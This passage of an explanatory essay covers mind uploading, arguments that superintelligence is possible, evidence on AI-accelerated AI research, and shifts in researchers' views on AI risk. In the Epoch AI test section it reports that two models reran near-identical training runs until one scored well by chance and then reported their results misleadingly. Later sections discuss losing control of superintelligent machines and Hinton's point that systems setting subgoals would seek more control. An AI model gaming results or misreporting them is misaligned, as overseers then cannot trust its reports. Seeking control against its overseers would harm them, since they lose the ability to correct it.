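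One way to find out would be to scramble the connections in Eon's brain model and rerun the demonstration. If virtual dust still made the fly groom, the real wiring would have contributed nothing. If the grooming stopped, that would mean the real wiring had selected the behaviour, though it had not moved the legs. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thinks everyone who builds such models should make this kind of comparison. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, said any random network attached to the same body might produce a walking fly, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's was better because the company had not published the details.

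Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the creator of its brain model, largely agreed with the critics. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He added that the company had partly wanted to show people that such work was exciting and no longer science fiction. The demonstration would probably have caused little trouble under either of Shiu's names. Preserving Hope said that no fly neuroscientist would have objected if Eon had announced only that it had joined a brain model to a body model.

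Something close to this happened in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's connectome. Programmers used the new map to make virtual flies play the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, and one person made a virtual fly trade cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly could play only the one track it had learned. Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", but he was happy to see the public enjoying a connectome. He also thought that the new map could greatly improve the simulations, because it includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked.

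### Six researchers at MIT

In 2026 the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, asked six of its researchers whether anyone could, or should, move a human consciousness to a machine. None ruled it out. They are a poor sample of neuroscientists, because five of the six work in two laboratories, Ila Fiete's and Ed Boyden's. Boyden's group was working with Nectome when MIT ended the subcontract in 2018. In 2026 MIT was publicising two of his doctoral students who work towards digital brains or the brain maps needed to build them.

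Fiete, a professor who directs a centre for computational neuroscience, was the most positive. She said consciousness transfer "could be possible" and mentioned recent studies that used wiring maps to infer what individual neurons do. She thought the hard part would be extending this to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits are for. She doubted anybody could stop people from pursuing the idea, but hoped society could limit how they did it.

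Jeffrey Brown, one of Boyden's students, builds AI agents that help map brains. He said that scientists have no agreed standard for when a copy would be good enough. He also worried that people might sacrifice their health, or hand over control of their lives, for a digital model that was not really them. Catherine Liang, who studies with Fiete, said the process might only make a copy while the original person died.

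Davy Deng, Boyden's other student, is working at MIT towards a digital worm built from a real worm's wiring, the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. He said that when he mentions whole brain emulation in Silicon Valley "people lean forward", but in Boston he tends to get "some suspicious looks". Eon is based in San Francisco, where a bold claim can attract investors. In Boston, Deng is more likely to be talking to academics, whose careers depend on what other scientists think of them.

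Better data on neurons would not settle the doubts of Alan Jasanoff and Caitlin Lienkaemper. Jasanoff said that a complete map of the brain's activity still might not explain why experiences feel the way they do, and wondered what would give a virtual life any purpose. Lienkaemper, a mathematical neuroscientist in Fiete's group, accepted that a very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, but saw no reason to trust any current way of measuring consciousness. She objected mainly to the ambition itself, which she called a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul, and said that she is her body as much as she is her thoughts. She thought it impractical and selfish to put so much effort into digital immortality instead of protecting the Earth's ecosystems.

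## The argument that superintelligence is possible

Unlike the argument for uploading, the argument that superintelligence is possible depends only on what machines can do, especially whether they can do their designers' work.

### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

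Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many writers leave out that condition, but Gizmodo quotes it. Good wanted someone to build the machine because he thought human survival depended on having one early. He predicted that one would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

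He also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is the weakest part of his reasoning. If a machine improves on its designers' work, at least one further step was possible, but the next might be much smaller or much harder.

### Chalmers's premises

Good's idea spent decades mostly outside universities, and Chalmers suspected that academics resisted it because it seemed so speculative. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he rewrote it as a list of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected:

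1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI that is more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI that is more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

He uses "human-level" to mean at least as intelligent as an average person. A superintelligence would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Every line of the argument includes the words "absent defeaters", which cover disasters, a lack of interest in building the machines, and deliberate prevention. A lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater, so the qualification doesn't make the argument trivial.

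Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his argument is consistent with superintelligence arriving in 150 years. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

### Reaching human level

Chalmers offers two arguments that human-level AI is possible. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. This argument is easier to defend than the case for uploading because the emulation doesn't have to be a particular person. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so Koch's and Seth's doubts that computers can be conscious don't affect the argument.

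Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. He accepts that a critic can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. He also accepts that AI researchers have a long record of optimistic predictions that failed.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and founder of the Allen Institute, thought the difficulty of understanding the mind would hold up progress. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that scientists face a "complexity brake", because the more deeply they study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and new theory they need to get further. Allen and Greaves believed programmers would need a detailed scientific understanding of human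 cognition before they could write software to match it. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts they were attacking, answered that the genome contains too little information to specify such a complicated design for the brain, which must therefore repeat simpler patterns many times.

The complexity brake describes neuroscience quite well, since researchers have long struggled to understand a worm's nervous system of just 302 neurons. It has been a poor guide to AI because developers found a way to build capable systems without first understanding cognition. They train neural networks on enormous amounts of data and often cannot explain how the resulting networks work.

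Three prominent AI researchers have raised different doubts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, warned in 2017 that people misjudge machines by treating them like human beings. A person who can describe a photograph of people playing Frisbee almost certainly knows what a Frisbee is for, but a program that can do the same may not. The example is dated, since today's language models can answer questions about Frisbees, but his general warning that performance on a task can make a machine seem more competent than it is still applies.

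Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that progress on narrow tasks does not necessarily lead towards general intelligence. She thinks that human intelligence relies heavily on common sense and on having a body. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds that systems trained mainly to predict text will never reach human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn how the physical world works. But he expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. He disputes the method and the timetable, so he could accept Chalmers's conclusion.

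### Going beyond human level

Whether human-level AI leads to something better depends on how people build it. Chalmers points out that sexual reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because a more faithful copy of an ordinary mind is still an ordinary mind, although engineers could run it faster or make thousands of copies work together.

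Machine learning is more promising because its users can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. An opponent would have to argue that people happen to be near the upper limit of intelligence, or that engineers can build minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers finds both unlikely. There is no reason to expect that evolution brought human intelligence to the limit set by physics.

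A more practical objection is that machines which learn from people may run out of good examples. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers and a model can learn from its own attempts. It is harder to use when success is not clearly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. This could leave machines far ahead of people in some kinds of work and behind them in others.

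### When one improvement leads to another

The crucial assumption in Good's argument is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

Suppose the first doubling of a machine's capability takes two years, and each later doubling takes a fraction r of the time taken by the one before. The total time in years is

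2 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

If r is below 1, all the doublings together take no more than 2/(1 − r) years. If r is 1 or more, the total time grows without limit.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 9 months | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | No limit |
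| 1.1 | 4.7 years | 32 years | No limit |

The top row matches a forecast that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996. He assumed that doubling the speed of computers always takes two years of work, and that machines running twice as fast would do the work in half the time. He later abandoned the estimate. Physics would prevent a real machine from doubling its speed without limit in four years, but the machine might become extremely capable before reaching those physical limits.

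In the bottom row, where r is 1.1, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet the machine still becomes a thousand times more capable in 32 years. Evidence that r is above 1 would therefore count against a sudden leap to superintelligence, but it would not show that superintelligence is impossible.

Progress could also stop if each gain were smaller than the last. Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent improvement that leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains would never take the machine more than about 21 per cent beyond its starting point. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but doubts that they would be so severe. He argues that Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance.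 The comparison is suggestive, though Turing also had an unusual education and the work of other mathematicians to build on.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for it fail to overcome the case for scepticism. One reason for scepticism is that research tends to get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping the density of computer chips doubling at its usual rate had come to take 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is an increase of roughly 15 per cent per doubling.

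Progress can speed up even as each advance gets harder, because better machines can also do more research. If each doubling of capability makes the next one 15 per cent harder but lets the machines work 50 per cent faster, r is 1.15 divided by 1.5, or about 0.77, and progress speeds up. If the machines work only 10 per cent faster, r is about 1.05 and progress slows down. The figure for computer chips may not apply to AI, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harder AI research gets with each doubling or how much faster the machines do it.

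Experiments could hold progress back even if machines had plenty of ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

In this model, doubling the labour without buying more chips speeds up progress by only 46 per cent. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour. AI systems can supply labour far more easily than they can supply chips, factories and electricity.

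### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of this assumes that a system's capability is a quantity that can double. Many critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that a measure designed for people would work for machines. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the same scale.

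He therefore offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another ability people care about that improves along with it. A machine that is good at programming can write one that is better at it, which can write a better one still. If scientific reasoning improves with programming, it will improve rapidly too.

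This answers the complaint about definitions, but it makes the conclusion less general. For example, programming ability might improve explosively while political judgement hardly changes. Chalmers thinks enough abilities are linked for an explosion to be interesting, but he leaves open how strongly they are linked.

### AI research with AI help

The best evidence on whether machines can speed up their own development comes from AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

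The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

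If METR is right, recent progress behaved like a series with r below 1. But the r in the table describes machines that speed themselves up without extra outside help, while Anthropic was also growing. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not cause the acceleration. But Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more computing power for testing ideas, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

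Employees reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If research labour had grown twelvefold, Tadepalli's formula would put progress at nearly four times the old pace even without extra chips, which is about double METR's estimate. Either the employees overestimated their gains, or much of the extra work did not lead to better models.

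These findings weaken the claim that diminishing returns have already slowed progress to a crawl. METR saw no significant evidence that shortages of ideas, compute or data would block progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation holds only if r stays below 1, which one year of acceleration can't establish.

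### The ideas still come mostly from people

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could have good ideas of their own, as well as do more work on other people's, by asking them to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the group gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and no internet access. The models had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the method.

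OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, with a method that on a generous reading achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But the method made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one run scored better by chance, then reported their results misleadingly.

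Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better, but they still failed to match it. So the models had trouble both thinking of an idea and carrying it out. This was a single task. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Other tests have produced similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported further tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly at coding, but METR's staff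 found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results support the critics who doubt that intelligence is one quantity. They also fit Mitchell's warning about narrow progress, although machines now do a very long list of things well. It is risky to assume that people will remain better than machines at coming up with good ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers who handled the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with the company's programming assistant. One admitted having no confidence that the human advantage would last.

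Brooks's distinction between performance and competence also has recent support. METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam compares estimates based on such benchmarks with records of real work. From the records, he calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This is partly because an expert can finish a job much faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison.

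OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning to give the agents more suitable tasks. The agents succeeded on 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models.

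### Possibility and control

A superintelligence could be possible without being dangerous, and Chalmers's premises leave open what goals it would have. Researchers began to discuss losing control of such a machine very early, because the mere possibility of one raises the problem. People control machines partly by understanding what they are doing and switching them off when necessary, and they might be unable to do either with a machine that could out-think them in every field. Turing wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Good's condition that the machine be docile addressed the same problem. Chalmers reasoned that a superintelligence's values might largely determine what happens in the world, so even a small chance of building one was reason to think about those values beforehand.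 Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for an institute that aimed to prevent an intelligence explosion from ending in catastrophe. This was years before the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took up the warning.

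## How AI researchers' attitudes changed

In 2008, most warnings about superintelligence still came from people outside AI research. That year, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of leading researchers to consider these warnings.

### The panel at Asilomar

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired the panel. The society asked them to respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines, and mentioned I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. In February 2009, 19 of the 25 met at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of a new way of altering genes, and the chairmen liked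 the association with responsible science.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted more attention to problems that researchers could already work on. Another group suggested examples, including protecting privacy and preparing for malicious software that could learn.

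Horvitz and Selman put no number on "low likelihood" and gave almost no argument for it. They came closest when they remarked that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing". They also wrote that the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI had advanced gradually. If the panel was comfortable because progress was slow, faster progress ought to have made it less comfortable.

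The panel did some boundary-work in its report, contrasting scientists with "futurists and science-fiction authors" and proposing to educate people outside the field. But unlike the Society for Cryobiology with cryonics, it didn't try to shut the subject down. Its members agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was.

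### Selman's second account

In his slides for a January 2015 talk, *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman), Selman recalled that the panel saw no great urgency and found the warnings alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He reported that five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers" because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written programs for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing could. In his view, even Stanley, a celebrated driverless car of 2005, drove "blind". Once software could recognise objects and speech, engineers could connect it to the older techniques and use them in real surroundings.

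The new perception came from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s. Those ideas had lacked several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, which Selman took as support for Moravec's belief that weak hardware had held AI back. He also admitted that the field had not seen this coming, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. The experts who felt comfortable in 2009 therefore did not foresee the most important development in their own subject. That is a reason to distrust their comfort, though it doesn't show that the alarmists forecast any better.

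Selman still saw large gaps in what AI programs could do. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni, another panel member, in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but programs of the time had trouble working this out. Today's language models can easily interpret such sentences.

He found no consensus on what to do. The biologists could keep a dangerous experiment inside a sealed laboratory. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly ban the face recognition used in the drones, which already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on what a system may do or a separate module that monitors it.

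Selman did not say how many researchers he meant by "a good fraction", so his account is an informed insider's impression. He was also speaking at a meeting organised by people concerned about the long-term future of AI.

### Four scientists and a film

The year before, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell had complained in the *Independent* that hardly anyone was studying the problem. Their article, published on 1 May 2014, had the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" in its headline. Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the only one of the four who worked in AI. The other three were physicists.

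Their starting point was *Transcendence*, a film in which a dying scientist's mind is uploaded to a computer and grows into a superintelligence. Their article discusses superintelligence but doesn't mention uploading. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They argued that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain, and they repeated Good's reasoning about machines that improve their own design. They wrote that people would prepare if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, yet they could name only four non-profit institutes that did serious work on the arrival of superintelligence.

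One of the four was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found that year. It organised the meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, at which Selman spoke. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on the organising committee. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk attended, as did Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson, from the small field of brain emulation, and at least five members of the AAAI panel. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anybody's remarks without permission, so that professors could discuss an intelligence explosion without their remarks appearing in the press.

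The meeting led to an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January, when it had more than 70 signatures. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal, printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were among the first to sign, and at least eight members of the 2009 panel also signed.

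The letter was easy to sign because it called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", credited the AAAI panel with having raised the subject, and never mentioned superintelligence or extinction. LeCun thought that human-level machines were far away, as Hinton and Bengio did at the time, and all three could still support it. The letter made research on AI safety respectable among people who had ignored it, but we can infer little from a signature about what the signer expected to happen.

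### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known reply a few weeks later. He had sat on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview, he compared efforts to stop AI becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. He said overpopulation might become a terrible problem there in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He made the same comparison a year later in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), but was much more worried about jobs.

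Ng allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and he never said that superintelligence was impossible. He argued that the problem wasn't worth pursuing yet, both because the danger was very distant and because work on it now would be unproductive. These reasons are independent, since a distant danger could still take a century to prepare for. Even a close danger could be too poorly understood for anyone to make progress.

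He supported the first part with an example from translation. Baidu's software had been trained on far more Chinese and English than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that text. Ng concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. Language models do still need vastly more text than a child does, but his conclusion has held up less well, because developers got machines to translate fluently by keeping the same inefficient way of learning and adding far more data and computing power. By 2023 Ng still didn't see how AI could cause human extinction, but he respected some of the people who did and set out to ask them about it.

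### Three changes of mind

Several prominent scientists publicly changed their views in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and its more capable successor, GPT-4. The three below had each spent decades thinking about how minds and machines work.

| | Earlier expectation for human-level AI | View in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, Indiana University | Hundreds of years away | Perhaps five years, perhaps 20; "I have no idea" |
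| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist, University of Toronto and Google | 30 to 50 years away, or longer | Machines already "very close" to being more intelligent than people |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist, Université de Montréal | Decades to centuries away | 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence |

Hofstadter is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about how a self can arise from lifeless parts. Sceptics often quoted his scornful criticism of ChatGPT's predecessors, GPT-2 and GPT-3. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from June 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had learned to program when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he thought of AI as the nearly hopeless art of making rigid systems behave fluidly. He had always thought computers could rival people in principle, but he had never imagined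 they would do so in his lifetime, let alone surpass them.

Computers then began to do things they weren't supposed to be able to do, starting with chess and going on to Go, translation and poetry. Hofstadter knew the new systems made ridiculous mistakes. He had just seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although 4 is such a number. But most of what they wrote made sense, and by his own theory symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. He felt he had to credit the systems with some meaning, and then with some ideas, thinking and perhaps some consciousness.

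He was also disturbed that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, because he had built his account of the mind on loops. A language model does have a loop of a kind, since each word it produces becomes part of its input. He thought almost every day about his fear that people would become as insignificant beside machines as cockroaches are beside people, though he was less sure that the machines would destroy anyone.

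His change of mind was more gradual than it looked. In 2014 he had told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified by where AI research was going. For several years he was alarmed by the direction of the field and scornful of its products. Those attitudes were consistent, but his scorn led sceptics to think he was less worried than he was.

Hinton changed his mind faster. He had helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and in May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the danger. Fortune (2023) reports that he told *MIT Technology Review* he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* (AI Business) says new language models, especially GPT-4, had made him realise how clever machines could get. He suggested comparing the technology of five years earlier with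 that of 2023 and projecting the difference forwards.

Hinton had long treated the brain as the model to imitate, but he now suspected that what happens inside these systems might be "a lot better than what is going on in the brain" (quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*). His argument was that digital machines can share what they learn by copying it exactly, while people have to talk. Speech carries only about 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading aloud a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take some 13,000 years, while computers can copy it in minutes or hours. So a machine that learned no better than a person could still come to know far more, because thousands of copies could learn different things and pool the results.

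At an MIT event that May, he explained why he thought such a machine would be hard to control. In remarks that MIT Sloan published, he said that if people let AI systems set their own subgoals, the systems would quickly learn that gaining more control helps with almost any other goal.

*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023) is the most detailed account of a researcher's change of mind. In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Russell's book on controlling superhuman machines. He understood the argument and agreed that it deserved attention, but still thought it would become relevant only in the distant future. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. He concluded that the best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected.

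GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability Bengio had thought was missing. He had argued in his papers that deep learning needed new ingredients to achieve it. He now thought OpenAI had probably made this progress just by using more computing power, longer training and perhaps better data. He was also two years into research that might close the remaining gap. If that worked, human-level AI could be close, and by Hinton's reasoning about digital machines, superhuman AI would follow automatically.

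Bengio argued that this was hard to accept because people want to believe their work does good, and turn to reassuring arguments before they face the possibility that it is destructive. He found himself thinking about his grandchild, then 20 months old. He also warned that his own judgement might be biased, and began his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by saying that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry.

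Some people who welcomed these warnings did not accept the science behind them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for years, thought Hinton was wrong about how much such systems understand. But in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus praised him for speaking out and said he was right about what was at stake.

### One sentence about extinction

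In March 2023 Bengio and many other researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It notes that no leaders of Meta had signed. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that others shared those concerns. Researchers who privately worried about extinction could now say so alongside the field's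 most cited scientists.

The sentence doesn't give a probability, date or mechanism. People could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, and even if they feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses more than rogue machines. Its brevity helped attract a remarkable list of signatories but hid their disagreements. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, had second thoughts within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), he said he did worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots, mostly because they could act directly on the physical world. But he expected any new danger to appear in milder forms long before it became catastrophic, and he resolved to stop signing group statements.

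Others had objected from the start. When Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that AI was already doing harm and that experts had been saying so for years. In June, AI researchers including Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter made a similar case in The Conversation and called superhuman AI even more speculative than general AI. In July, more than 1,370 company founders, executives and academics signed a counter-letter, according to Fortune (2023). The signatories declared that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would do great good if people made the right decisions about it.

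### *Nature* and its critics

The most authoritative objection was a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand, which draws attention away from the real issues. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

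The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), complained that *Nature*'s editors had dismissed the concern "pretty summarily, without engagement". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied at greater length in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), calling it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. *Nature* printed a letter from them that October. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise thought that people could take extinction seriously and still talk about present harms.

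Price then developed the argument alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He reasoned that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he took this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of a technology that might cause human extinction. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be extraordinarily confident that it isn't real. Price thought *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to be that confident, particularly when Russell and other leading scientists disagreed.

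Price compared the editors to the NASA officials who overruled engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. He admitted that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because those engineers had designed the part that failed, while nobody has yet designed a superintelligence.

He argues against dismissing the risk, though he said he took no side on whether it was real. His argument doesn't show how much attention the risk deserves compared with discrimination or fraud, which was the concern of *Nature*'s editors. Price and Connelly also had a stake in the answer, since Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Connelly was running it. The editors' claim that talk of doomsday crowds out other problems could have been tested, for instance by counting news stories or grants, but neither they nor these critics offered such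 evidence.

### From research to prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this time naming superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. In a later newsletter, the institute reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

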